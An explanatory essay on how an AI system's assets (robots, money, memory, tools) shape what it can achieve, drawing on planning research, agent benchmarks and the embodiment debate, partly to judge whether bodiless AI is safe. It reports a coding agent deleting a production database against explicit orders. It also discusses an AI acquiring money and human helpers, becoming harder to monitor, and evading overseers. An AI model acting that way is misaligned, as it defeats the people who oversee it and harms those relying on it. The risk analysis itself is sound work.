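# How bodies, tools and other assets affect what an AI can achieve

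## What an AI's assets are and what is claimed about them

An AI system's assets are anything it can use to act on the world, such as a robot body, tools, money, computing power, information, or people who will act for it. What the system achieves depends on its assets and on its skill at choosing how to use them, and writers on AI disagree about how much each matters. The disagreement matters in practice because most leading AI systems are software that runs on companies' computers, owns nothing, and has no body. Some people find that reassuring, while others think a clever enough system could acquire whatever it lacked.

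### One goal, three endowments

Suppose that an AI has to get a broken water pump replaced in a building several hundred kilometres from the computers it runs on.

In the easiest version of replacing a pump, the AI controls a robot in the pump room with a spare pump beside it. The AI closes the valve, undoes the bolts, lifts out the old pump, fits the new one and reopens the valve. If a bolt sticks, the AI sees this at once through the robot's camera and can try something else.

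If the AI has a bank account instead of the robot and the spare part, it has to work out which model of pump the building needs, find a supplier and a plumber, get someone to unlock the door on the right day, and check afterwards that the new pump works. This takes more steps, and several of them fail if the AI wrongly predicts what other people will do. Money still helps a great deal, because a plumber who doesn't care about the building will come if paid.

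Finally, the AI may have only a channel for messages. Someone else must then supply the pump, the labour and the key, and the AI has to find that person and give them a reason to help. This may be very hard, but a one-line message is enough if it reaches a caretaker who already wants the pump mended. If nobody the AI can reach is able to get into the building or knows anyone who can, no message will work.

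The assets an agent has when it starts on a goal are its endowment. An agent with a different endowment has a different action set, meaning the actions open to it at a given moment. Turning a bolt is in the action set of the AI with the robot and in neither of the others. Roboticists have formalized this. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) models an affordance, or possibility for action, as a relation between an agent and an object. On this model, a robot can grasp a mug only if its capabilities fit that mug, and those capabilities stem from the components it owns. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) introduces OntoBOT, a formal vocabulary for service robots that links each action to the affordances it requires. A program using OntoBOT can infer that a robot without the necessary physical capabilities cannot execute a task.

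That inference concerns feasibility, or whether any plan at all reaches the goal from the endowment. Planning difficulty is something else: how much search, foresight and accurate prediction the agent needs to find and carry out a plan that works. With a willing caretaker, the pump job is feasible and easy. With a suspicious stranger it is feasible and difficult. With nobody in reach it is infeasible, and a cleverer AI would do no better. (Constrainedness, which compares the supply of a resource with the least that any successful plan uses, puts a number on how near a shortage comes to that last case.)

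### Intelligence, capability and power

The term "powerful AI" often conflates intelligence, capability and power. Intelligence is roughly how well an agent turns whatever assets it has into outcomes it prefers. A capability is a task the agent can carry out once it has the assets the task requires. Power is what the agent can bring about with the assets it controls now. If an AI has learned to replace a pump using a robot and someone unplugs the robot, the AI is less powerful, but it is just as intelligent and still has that capability.

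The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would put presidents and dictators at the top of the scale. Patel accepts the point and argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while a Britain with many Trevithicks built an empire. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also separate capability from power, and they attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence.

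In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force" and regards creating agents much more intelligent than humans as playing with fire. A reader replying to Patel suggests that AI might get such power from thousands of near-identical copies, which could pursue shared goals and combine a physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's feel for people, as hardly any single human does.

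Patel's evidence is about humans, who differ from one another in intelligence only within a narrow range. A weak link between intelligence and power within that range is little evidence about a system far outside it. Carlsmith, meanwhile, does not settle how intelligence turns into control of anything. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly, and by what route, a very intelligent system with few assets could get more.

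### Measuring intelligence against resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to separate intelligence from resources in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Aiming at the Target*, he starts with a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. He argues that the more intelligent an agent is, the higher we should expect the actual outcome to be in its own ranking. On this view, planning means hitting a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. For example, nearly all sequences of turns a driver could take fail to reach the supermarket.

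In *Optimization* he proposes a way to measure this. Take all the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and compare their number, or their volume if one cannot count them, with that of all possible outcomes:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits.

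In the pump example, if one in a million of the states the building could be in next week includes a properly fitted new pump, an AI that gets the pump fitted scores 20 bits, whether it had a robot on site or only a message channel. The score measures the result but not the resources the agent had. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of 28 October 2008, Yudkowsky therefore proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he reserves "intelligence" for agents that do well on this score across many domains. Without this correction, natural selection would seem highly intelligent for producing the butterfly, even though this took billions of years and an entire planet.

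Bits are also a poor guide to planning difficulty. A commenter on a later post in the series, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, imagines a program that must output ten million bits in which no bit differs from its neighbour. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a few lines of code can score 9,999,999 bits. Ten million bits that play as a pleasant song score lower, because many more sequences qualify, yet the song is much harder to produce. Yudkowsky answers that one should also ask how hard it is to find a method that solves the problem. That seems right, but it means we need to estimate the rarity of an outcome and the difficulty of planning for it separately.

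The division by resources drew the heavier criticism. Readers of *Aiming at the Target* asked how the definition differed from a definition of power, since money and connections also help people steer events. One reader pointed out that dividing by resources works only if there is an independent way to value unlike resources, and gave the example of comparing a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people with a person carrying a lot of powerful weapons. Which of them has the better resources depends on the situation and on how intelligent each of them is, so measuring intelligence this way requires already knowing something about their intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes output on a task as a function of all the inputs and shows how much each extra unit of an input adds.

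In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that dividing by "total resources" is "handwaving". Market prices would put robots, cash and computing time on one scale, but they reflect the judgments of the people who set them, and a more powerful system might value the same things quite differently. He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another when it does better with the same resources.

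A partial ordering is enough to compare minds with the same endowment, or different endowments for the same mind. A commenter on *Optimization* compares endowments using himself as the example. Given a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he might put together a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could manage at best a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. The ordering can't generally be used to rank a brilliant system with a message channel against a mediocre one with a factory. People tend to want that comparison when they ask whether an AI's lack of a body makes it safe, and they have to make it separately for each goal.

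In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information system to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, adapting as it gains experience. If a system has a known method and enough resources to run it, he considers this ordinary computation and sees no need to call it intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they rejected any mention of resource limits as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would consider it more intelligent than the human just because it had a smaller brain. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from those with unlimited resources,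 and don't necessarily become more like them as their resources grow. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed reply to a later version of Wang's definition, accepts much of it but argues that success at tasks should count for a little more.

By resources, Wang chiefly means memory, processing speed and time. An AI in a large data centre may have plenty of those and still have no way to touch a pump, so his claim about scarce resources doesn't imply that lacking tools or a body brings out intelligence. His other condition, insufficient knowledge, applies better, because the AI with only a message channel has to act without knowing who holds the key or what would persuade them.

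### Control, ownership and surroundings

The AI in the pump example didn't need to own anything. Legal title is ownership that a court would recognise. Effective control is the ability to decide how to use an asset, whoever legally owns it. Effective control, rather than legal title, enlarges an action set. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The system had access to the database but no title to it. Some writers propose letting AI systems own property, but title would add little to what an AI can do if its operator could still block every payment. An inventory of an AI's assets should therefore list what the AI can direct and note how easily someone could take each item away.

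What an AI can achieve also depends on the environment it acts in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, distinguish simulated, mediated and physical environments. In a simulated environment, such as a board game, the agent acts within a bounded space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, it affects the outside world only through humans, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, it moves real objects without a human in between, and nobody can simply reset the results. They rate an agent's "efficacy" from E.0 to E.5 by combining the type of environment with how much the agent can change within it.

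In their matrix, an agent that can only observe is rated E.0 in every environment. An agent with constrained impact in a simulated environment is rated E.1. The rating rises by one level for each step from a simulated to a mediated to a physical environment, and by one level for each step from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive impact. Only an agent with comprehensive impact in a physical environment reaches E.5.

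Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at E.1, the chat model ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control at E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car at E.4. AlphaGo's mastery of Go does not raise its rating, because the scale separates skill from reach. They add that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone gives it new tools or a new setting.

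The AI with the robot works in a physical environment, and the AI with the message channel works in a mediated one. The AI with the bank account also works mostly in a mediated environment, though an order sent from a website to an automated warehouse involves very little human judgement. The matrix puts a system with comprehensive influence through people on the same level as a self-driving car, which looks low for a system that could direct a whole government by persuasion. Its makers call it a heuristic and say that the weights may need adjusting.

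### Three claims about assets and danger

Arguments about AI systems without bodies or property usually rest on some version of these claims:

- Assets make goals easier to reach.
- Shortage forces an agent into more sophisticated planning.
- A capable system without assets is therefore less dangerous.

The claim about danger already appears in work on governance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents operating only in fully contained or simulated environments may need only basic controls, but note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping them.

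"Dangerous" covers a wide range of harm here. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It draws 40 such scenarios from 130 works, 12 of them concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. An AI that lacks assets might be unable to cause the most severe of these harms but still able to cause the least severe.

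Even if the claims about ease and planning are true, they are not enough to establish the claim about danger. Making a harmful plan harder protects people only if it becomes too hard for the system in question, and capable systems are the best at hard plans. A shortage of assets protects people much more reliably when it makes the harm impossible, because skill cannot overcome that. So for any particular harm, we need to know whether the shortage makes it impossible or only laborious.

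An AI's assets can also change over time. An AI that can only exchange messages today may have money after a month of paid work, and someone to do physical tasks for it once it has persuaded one employee to help. Getting those assets may be far easier than carrying out a harmful plan without them.

The claims about ease and planning don't cover what the system would choose to do. It might wait, trade or cooperate. A shortage of assets could even make an AI harder to monitor, because its overseers have more to work out when it must act through people over many steps than when it sends a robot into the pump room.

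Someone judging a particular system therefore has to work out, in this order:

- how its assets change the plans it needs;
- what a body would add, including whether intelligence itself depends on having one, as the embodiment hypothesis holds;
- how far its skill can replace missing resources;
- what it could obtain without a body, through people, money and machines;
- how long it would still need human labour and industry;
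- what it would choose to do while it has little.

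## How assets change the plan an agent needs

We can see what an asset does for an agent by changing only the agent's endowment and keeping the goal and the planner the same. A planner is whatever chooses the actions, such as a search program, a language model or a person. The three versions of the pump job were one such comparison. An extra asset can make a goal achievable. It also changes how much work it takes to find a plan, sometimes increasing it.

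### More actions, more to search

If an agent has ten possible actions and a new asset gives it an eleventh, the best result it can achieve doesn't get worse, because it can ignore the new action and use any plan it had before. This assumes that the asset costs nothing to keep and that nobody reacts to it. For example, a caretaker who would have opened the door to a plumber might lock it to keep out the AI's robot, and the AI would then lose any plan that relied on the plumber getting in.

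The guarantee covers only the best plan available, which the agent still has to find. If a planner can't tell which actions are useful, it might have to check all bᵈ possible sequences, where b is the number of actions available at each step and d is the number of steps. Ten actions over 12 steps give 10¹² sequences, which would take a program more than 11 days to check at a million per second. If a tool adds two actions but shortens the plan to four steps, there are only 12⁴ = 20,736 sequences, which the same program can check in about a fiftieth of a second.

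If b′ and d′ are the number of actions and steps once the agent has the tool, the tool shrinks the search when

d′ ln b′ < d ln b

In the example, the left side is 4 × ln 12 ≈ 9.9 and the right side is 12 × ln 10 ≈ 27.6.

Some tools make the search for a plan larger. Suppose an agent has ten actions and needs a 12-step plan. A toolbox that adds ten actions but removes only one step leaves the planner with 20¹¹ possible sequences, about 200 times as many as before. The toolbox would have to shorten the plan to nine steps to make the search smaller. A tool that adds two actions and removes no steps makes the search almost nine times as large.

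The length of the plan, d, usually matters more than the number of available actions, b. Doubling the actions from 10 to 20 raises ln b by only 30%, while doubling the steps doubles d. This is a large part of why money makes planning easier. Paying a plumber replaces all the steps of finding someone who might help and giving them a reason to.

The count exaggerates how much extra options hurt a competent planner, who wouldn't check every sequence. Someone who buys a drill, for example, doesn't reconsider how to make breakfast. The count also leaves out how many of the sequences work. If a thousand of the trillion sequences work, a planner trying them in random order will find one after about a billion tries, compared with about half a trillion if only one works. How many work depends a lot on how much fuel, money or time the agent has.

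### A delivery round with too little fuel

Constrainedness, or C, is the supply of a resource divided by the least amount that any successful plan uses. For example, a van has to deliver parcels from a depot to three customers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and then return. It uses one unit of fuel per kilometre. Ana lives 6 km from the depot, Ben 8 km and Cleo 4 km. Ana lives 4 km from Ben and 8 km from Cleo, and Ben lives 6 km from Cleo.

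The van can visit the customers in six orders, which are three loops that it can drive in either direction. Visiting Ana, then Ben, then Cleo takes 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 20 units of fuel. The order Ben, Ana, Cleo takes 24, and Ana, Cleo, Ben takes 28. So every plan uses at least 20 units.

| Fuel | C | Orders that work | Orders tried, on average, to find one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
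| 25 | 1.25 | 4 of 6 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 2 of 6 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 of 6 | all six fail |

The last column assumes that the planner picks orders at random without repeating any. With three customers there are six possible orders, which anyone can check on paper, but with 15 there are about 1.3 trillion.

Having little fuel also makes mistakes harder to notice. With 21 units, a driver who goes to Ben first can no longer finish, because finishing from there takes at least 16 more units and the van has 13 left. But the mistake doesn't show until the van has delivered all three parcels and runs out of fuel 3 km short of the depot. With 25 units, the driver can go to Ben first and still finish.

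With 19 units of fuel, no order of deliveries works. One more unit would be enough. So would a new road that cut the distance between the depot and Ana from 6 km to 4 km, since the best loop would then take 18 units. The dispatcher could also phone Cleo and ask her to collect her parcel from the depot, which would leave an 18 km loop for the other two. An asset can therefore raise C by adding to the supply or by reducing the amount the goal requires. But if the dispatcher already had a phone and Cleo was willing to come, an 18-unit plan was always available, and C was never below 1.

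### Planning programs as C approaches 1

The most direct evidence on shortage comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions. *Resource-Constrained Planning* (Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller, 2012) tested a wide range of these programs on 450 problems of three kinds. In NoMystery, trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. In TPP, a buyer with a limited budget must buy a list of products from markets that charge different prices. In Rovers, vehicles with limited energy collect rock samples and images and pass them to a lander. The fuel, money and energy could not be replenished.

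Controlling C requires knowing the smallest supply that still allows a solution. The researchers wrote special solvers to find it for NoMystery and Rovers, and took the TPP problems from an earlier study that had also controlled C. Each problem came in versions with 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 times the smallest supply, and the NoMystery and Rovers problems also had a version with twice that supply. The versions of a problem differed only in supply, so any change in a program's success came from that difference.

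When two trucks have separate tanks, there is no single least amount of fuel they need, because one truck can use less if the other uses more. Nakhost and colleagues therefore define C as the largest number by which all the supplies can be divided at once with the problem still solvable.

Most of the programs accept any plan that works, including FF, LPG and LAMA, which had all been top performers at international planning competitions. These programs did very well when resources were plentiful and badly when they were scarce, with C close to 1. Near 1, the researchers' own program, Arvand2, typically solved at least six times as many problems as its rivals, with some exceptions. For example, LPG kept up with it on TPP.

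They also ran five programs that look for an optimal plan. These solved only small NoMystery problems, but on those problems, when C was near 1, they beat the programs that accept any plan. C made little difference to one of the five.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Improving Local Search for Resource-Constrained Planning* (2010), tested planning programs on five larger NoMystery problems at seven values of C. All the programs that accept any plan excelled when C was large but became "rather useless" as it approached 1. The only program that required an optimal plan solved one of the five problems at each value above 1 and none at exactly 1.

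The 2010 study attributes the collapse to the heuristic that most successful planning programs use, a quick estimate of how far a situation is from the goal. To keep the estimate quick, the programs ignore the harmful side effects of actions, including the use of fuel. They therefore plan as if the tank never emptied, which is harmless when the tank is full but leads to the collapse when there is barely enough fuel.

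A good part of the difficulty near C = 1 came from the programs. Arvand2 uses the same kind of heuristic as the others and has no explicit handling of resources, but it solved many problems that they couldn't, with no extra fuel, because it explores more. It takes many random walks through the possible actions, and when it gets stuck, it restarts from somewhere along one of its more promising earlier attempts.

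Arvand2 did worse when the same total budget was spread more evenly over two trucks or rovers, especially when C was small. Nakhost and colleagues suggest that the planner then has to reason more about which vehicle to use. Splitting an AI's money among several accounts and the favours it is owed among several people may likewise make its planning harder.

But C is not a general measure of difficulty. The 2010 study notes that it is easy to construct problems that are hard even with a large C, or easy at C = 1. For example, if the delivery van has only one road to drive, it has no route to plan, no matter how little spare fuel it has.

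Other work on search does find that problems tend to be hardest near the limit. Cohen and Beck (2017), in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, studied greedy best-first search, which always continues from the situation that looks closest to the goal. They found that the hardest problems for this method were where problems switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Gent and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, use a more general measure than the supply ratio and describe such problems as being on a "knife-edge". A search has to go deep into one of these problems before it looks any more or less solvable, as happened to the driver who went to Ben first.

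### Well-supplied problems that take very long

A generous supply makes problems easier on average, but some searches still take extremely long. *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning* (Cohen and Beck, 2018) reports 1,000 runs of a slightly randomized greedy best-first search on a single NoMystery problem at each of several values of C, the ratio of the fuel available to the minimum needed. At C = 1 there were hardly any outliers. At C = 3 the problem was much easier on average, but a few runs took longer than the longest run at C = 1.

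These runs were so long that the average never settled as the researchers added more runs, and the curve that best fitted them has an infinite mean. As the researchers increased C further, the problem eventually became easy in every run. In Rovers, the very long runs appeared at C = 5 and C = 6, so "plenty" can mean quite different amounts in different problems.

Local minima, where every nearby move looks like a step away from the goal, may explain this. Cohen and Beck (2018) found in *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS* that the depth of these minima changes greatly with how constrained the problem is. A search can spend nearly all its time in a deep minimum, and restarting with some randomness helps it escape.

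If an AI has plenty of resources for a task but gets stuck, one failed test run is weak evidence that it can't do the task, since the next attempt may finish quickly.

Shortage therefore forces an agent into more sophisticated planning only within a range above C = 1. The width of that range depends on the problem and on how well the planner tracks what it uses. Well above the range, extra supply saves little planning effort. Below C = 1, no plan that uses the existing actions can work, so the agent needs more of the resource or a new route to the goal.

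### Counting an agent's options in bits

C is about one goal. It doesn't help much when nobody knows what an AI is trying to do, which may well be the position of the people overseeing it. For that case one can measure how much the AI's assets let it affect at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the most information that an agent can put into its future through its actions, as far as its own sensors can tell:

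empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors show afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart.

Suppose the robot in the pump room can leave the valve open or closed and the motor on or off. There are four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it can also switch a heater on or off, there are eight outcomes and its empowerment is 3 bits. A second remote control for the same valve adds an action but no outcome, so empowerment stays at 3 bits. The heater adds only about half a bit if its switch ends up in the wrong position 11% of the time, and nothing if the robot can't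 sense whether the heater is on.

Empowerment and Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power are both expressed in bits, but empowerment describes an agent's position before it acts, while optimization power scores the outcome it has achieved. Empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. A bank account lets an AI change very little in the pump room over the next minute, but over a month it may open up more outcomes than the robot does.

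Empowerment ignores what the options are good for. Being able to switch a heater doesn't help to fit a pump, and an AI that can only send one of two messages has a single bit, which is enough if one of the messages reaches a willing caretaker. A low figure therefore doesn't show that an AI is unable to reach a particular goal. (Whether capable agents would seek out positions with many options, whatever their goals, is a separate argument.)

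### One model with two memories

The pump experiment is hard to run cleanly on real AI systems, because systems with and without robots usually differ in many other ways. But there is a good comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players.

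A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacts long histories instead of losing them. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

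| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard harness | Score with Provider Adapter harness | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the "max" setting, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

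With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, although the "none" setting beat "low". With the Provider Adapter's better memory, reasoning effort hardly mattered, and the model did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. This is what we would expect if assets replace planning. On the games that the model solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter, so it needed less work to reach the same goal. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

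Such jumps can have an ordinary cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar one, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces it to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

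The two changes gave the model information, in the form of its own earlier thinking, but no new moves in the games. The comparison is good evidence that this kind of asset can substitute for planning, but it doesn't show how well a robot or a bank account would.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own code. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. So an agent with general-purpose computing power can make some of the specific tools it lacks, at least when those tools are software.

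### Language models on a budget

Several recent experiments limit the resources a language model can use and test the effect. Raising the limit alone often does little. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and capped how often it could use each of two tools, web search and opening a page. It answered 10.3% of the questions correctly with a cap of 10, 10.5% with a cap of 30, and 12.6% with a cap of 100. Under the highest cap it made only about 14 searches per question on average, so it left most of the extra searches unused.

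Adding a running display of the remaining budget, along with brief advice on how to use it, raised the score to 12.8% with a cap of 10. That is about what a budget ten times larger had achieved without the display. With a cap of 100, the score rose to 14.6%. These gains are small, and scores varied by about a point between runs, but the display also helped two other models and improved results on two other sets of questions. Apparently an agent can get little from an asset because it doesn't keep track of what it has.

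How much a bigger budget helps also depends on the planner. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests models that operate a computer, with caps of 20, 30 or 40 steps on the same scenarios. Human reference solutions took about 10 steps on average and never more than 18, so C was at least 1.1 in every scenario, even with the 20-step cap. Claude Opus 5 almost never ran out of steps, and doubling the cap to 40 raised its pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the 20-step cap in 89.2% of rounds. Doubling the cap raised its pass rate from 3.0% to 13.0%, but it used much of the extra allowance to reread files and repeat commands.

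Other work keeps the budget fixed and improves the planning. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models 765 tasks, each with 20 tools. Each task had a budget of 50, and each tool had a random price between 5 and 50 per call, so a model could often afford only two or three calls. GPT-4.1 mini overspent in 32.8% of tasks, even though it was given the prices and its spending so far, and it passed 30.9% of all tasks. The researchers then added a program that simulates the rest of the model's plan before each call and blocks the call if the plan would exceed the budget. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate to 63.8% and GPT-5 nano's from 48.5% to 76.0%.

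They also give each pass rate as a share of the tasks that are solvable within the budget. Together, the two figures imply that about 82% of the tasks were solvable. Better planning would have made no difference on the other 18% or so, but GPT-4.1 mini failed about half of all the tasks through poor planning alone. Someone who saw only the 30.9% pass rate might have blamed the budget for every failure. The prices are invented, so the exact split can't be applied to real markets, but the same calculation would be useful in other evaluations.

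An agent with several goals has to divide a scarce supply among them. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve six problems on one shared budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what the model would use without a limit. They compared the results with the best allocation they could construct from the same model's separate attempts at each problem. The constructed allocation did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject and budget, and tied in the other. Some of the gap is due to hindsight, because the constructed allocation drew on a record the model didn't have, of which problems it solved and how much it used on each.

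With the tight budget, when a model missed a problem that the constructed allocation would have covered, it had usually used up the budget on the others. With the looser budget, it more often stopped partway. The models had already solved these problems individually, so they failed because they misjudged how much of the budget to use on each. Shortage added this planning task, which didn't exist when every problem had its own budget.

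An agent that notices when it can no longer succeed with what it has left can stop or look for more. Current models seem to be bad at noticing this. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed the runs of five leading models on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. At every turn they asked the model how much more it would need, and let it declare the task impossible. All five were too optimistic in all four settings. In failed runs, the models mostly still called the task feasible after using 60% of the budget, and gave a warning only in the last 20%.

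Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model that recognises a shortage late has less left for trying another route. Late recognition is a limitation of 2026 models, but Lin and colleagues found that training considerably improved a small model's estimates, so it would be risky to count on this limitation as a lasting safeguard.

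### Mistakes in comparing endowments

When comparing different sets of assets, people can easily change the goal too. An AI with a message channel can report the broken pump, while an AI with a robot can replace it. Saying that both can "deal with" the pump equally well hides this difference. In the delivery example, 19 units of fuel are enough if the van skips Cleo, but then her parcel stays at the depot.

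Easing the goal can affect planning time in the same way as adding resources, so planning time alone doesn't show which has changed. In one test, Cohen and Beck kept the resources fixed but required mechanics to check only some of 25 aeroplanes. As they reduced the number of required checks, they again found that most problems were easy but a few took extremely long searches.

When an agent's model and its assets both change, the difference in score can't be credited to the model alone. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports, including one from the technology news site TNW, compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%. That is still a large improvement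 over Sol, but the reports also credited the model with the effect of the Provider Adapter harness's better memory.

The hardest part of the comparison is finding the least amount that any plan could use. Nakhost and colleagues could control C in NoMystery and Rovers only because they had written special solvers for those problems, and on the larger problems the solvers could handle only one resource. Nobody has such a solver for running a company or evading an overseer. People who say that an AI lacks the assets for some goal have usually considered only the plans they can think of. The AI may think of one that needs less, like the dispatcher who remembers the phone.

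## What a body adds to an AI's capability

Most AI systems lack a body. In the pump example, a robot on site only gave the AI more actions to take, but some researchers think a body does much more for an agent than that. The strongest form of the embodiment hypothesis is that nothing can be intelligent without a body. More modest claims are that a body helps an agent learn, and that a suitable body makes a task easier to control because its shape and weight do work that a computer would otherwise have to do.

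If intelligence required a body, software in a data centre could never become very capable, and nobody would need to worry much about what it might acquire. The claims about learning and control don't imply this, because both could be true of a robot dog without applying to a system that writes code.

### Brooks's argument that intelligence needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case that intelligence requires a body around 1990, in essays such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* and *Intelligence without Representation*. Most AI programs of the time reasoned about symbols. A programmer described a room as a short list of facts, such as that a block was on a table, and the program worked out what to do from the list. Brooks objected that the programmer had already done the hard part by deciding which facts about the room mattered.

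Brooks's alternative was the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, so its builders have to connect it to the world through sensors and moving parts. A robot connected this way doesn't need a detailed internal description of its surroundings. As he put it, "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and the robot only has to look.

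Brooks also argued from evolution. Animals that could perceive and move about well took billions of years to appear, while writing and expert knowledge came at the very end, within a few thousand years of each other. He inferred that perceiving and moving are most of the problem, and that reasoning is fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. So he started by building simple but complete robots, with layers of control that each linked sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things and another made it wander, with no central planner above them.

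### What systems without bodies now do

Models trained mainly on text and images have since done things that Brooks's argument gave no reason to expect. GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic says that its model Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Anthropic's claim appears in a summary accompanying *Project Fetch* by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in which a Claude model failed to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball.

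These results refute the claim that a system needs its own body before it can reason well about difficult things. They also show that abilities can develop in a different order from Brooks's evolutionary one, since the models became good at language and mathematics before they could reliably find their way around an office.

Part of his position still holds. The models learned from text that people with bodies wrote, so they had second-hand access to facts such as ice being slippery. The results therefore don't show that intelligence could arise without any embodied source. Although this matters for the theory of mind, it hardly matters for judging an AI, because the text it can learn from already exists.

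A defender of Brooks could also point out that both successes came in settings with clear rules and fast feedback. A game responds to every move, and Lean accepts or rejects every step. This limits what the results show, but it also suggests that the useful part of having a body may be being able to act and see what happens, which software can do in a game or a computer terminal.

If we define intelligence as coping with the physical world, a body is necessary for intelligence by definition. But we couldn't learn from that definition what a system without a body could do with a bank account.

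### Walking without a motor or a computer

The passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990, demonstrates the claim about control. It is a pair of mechanical legs with no motor, sensor or computer, yet it walks down a gentle slope once someone sets it going.

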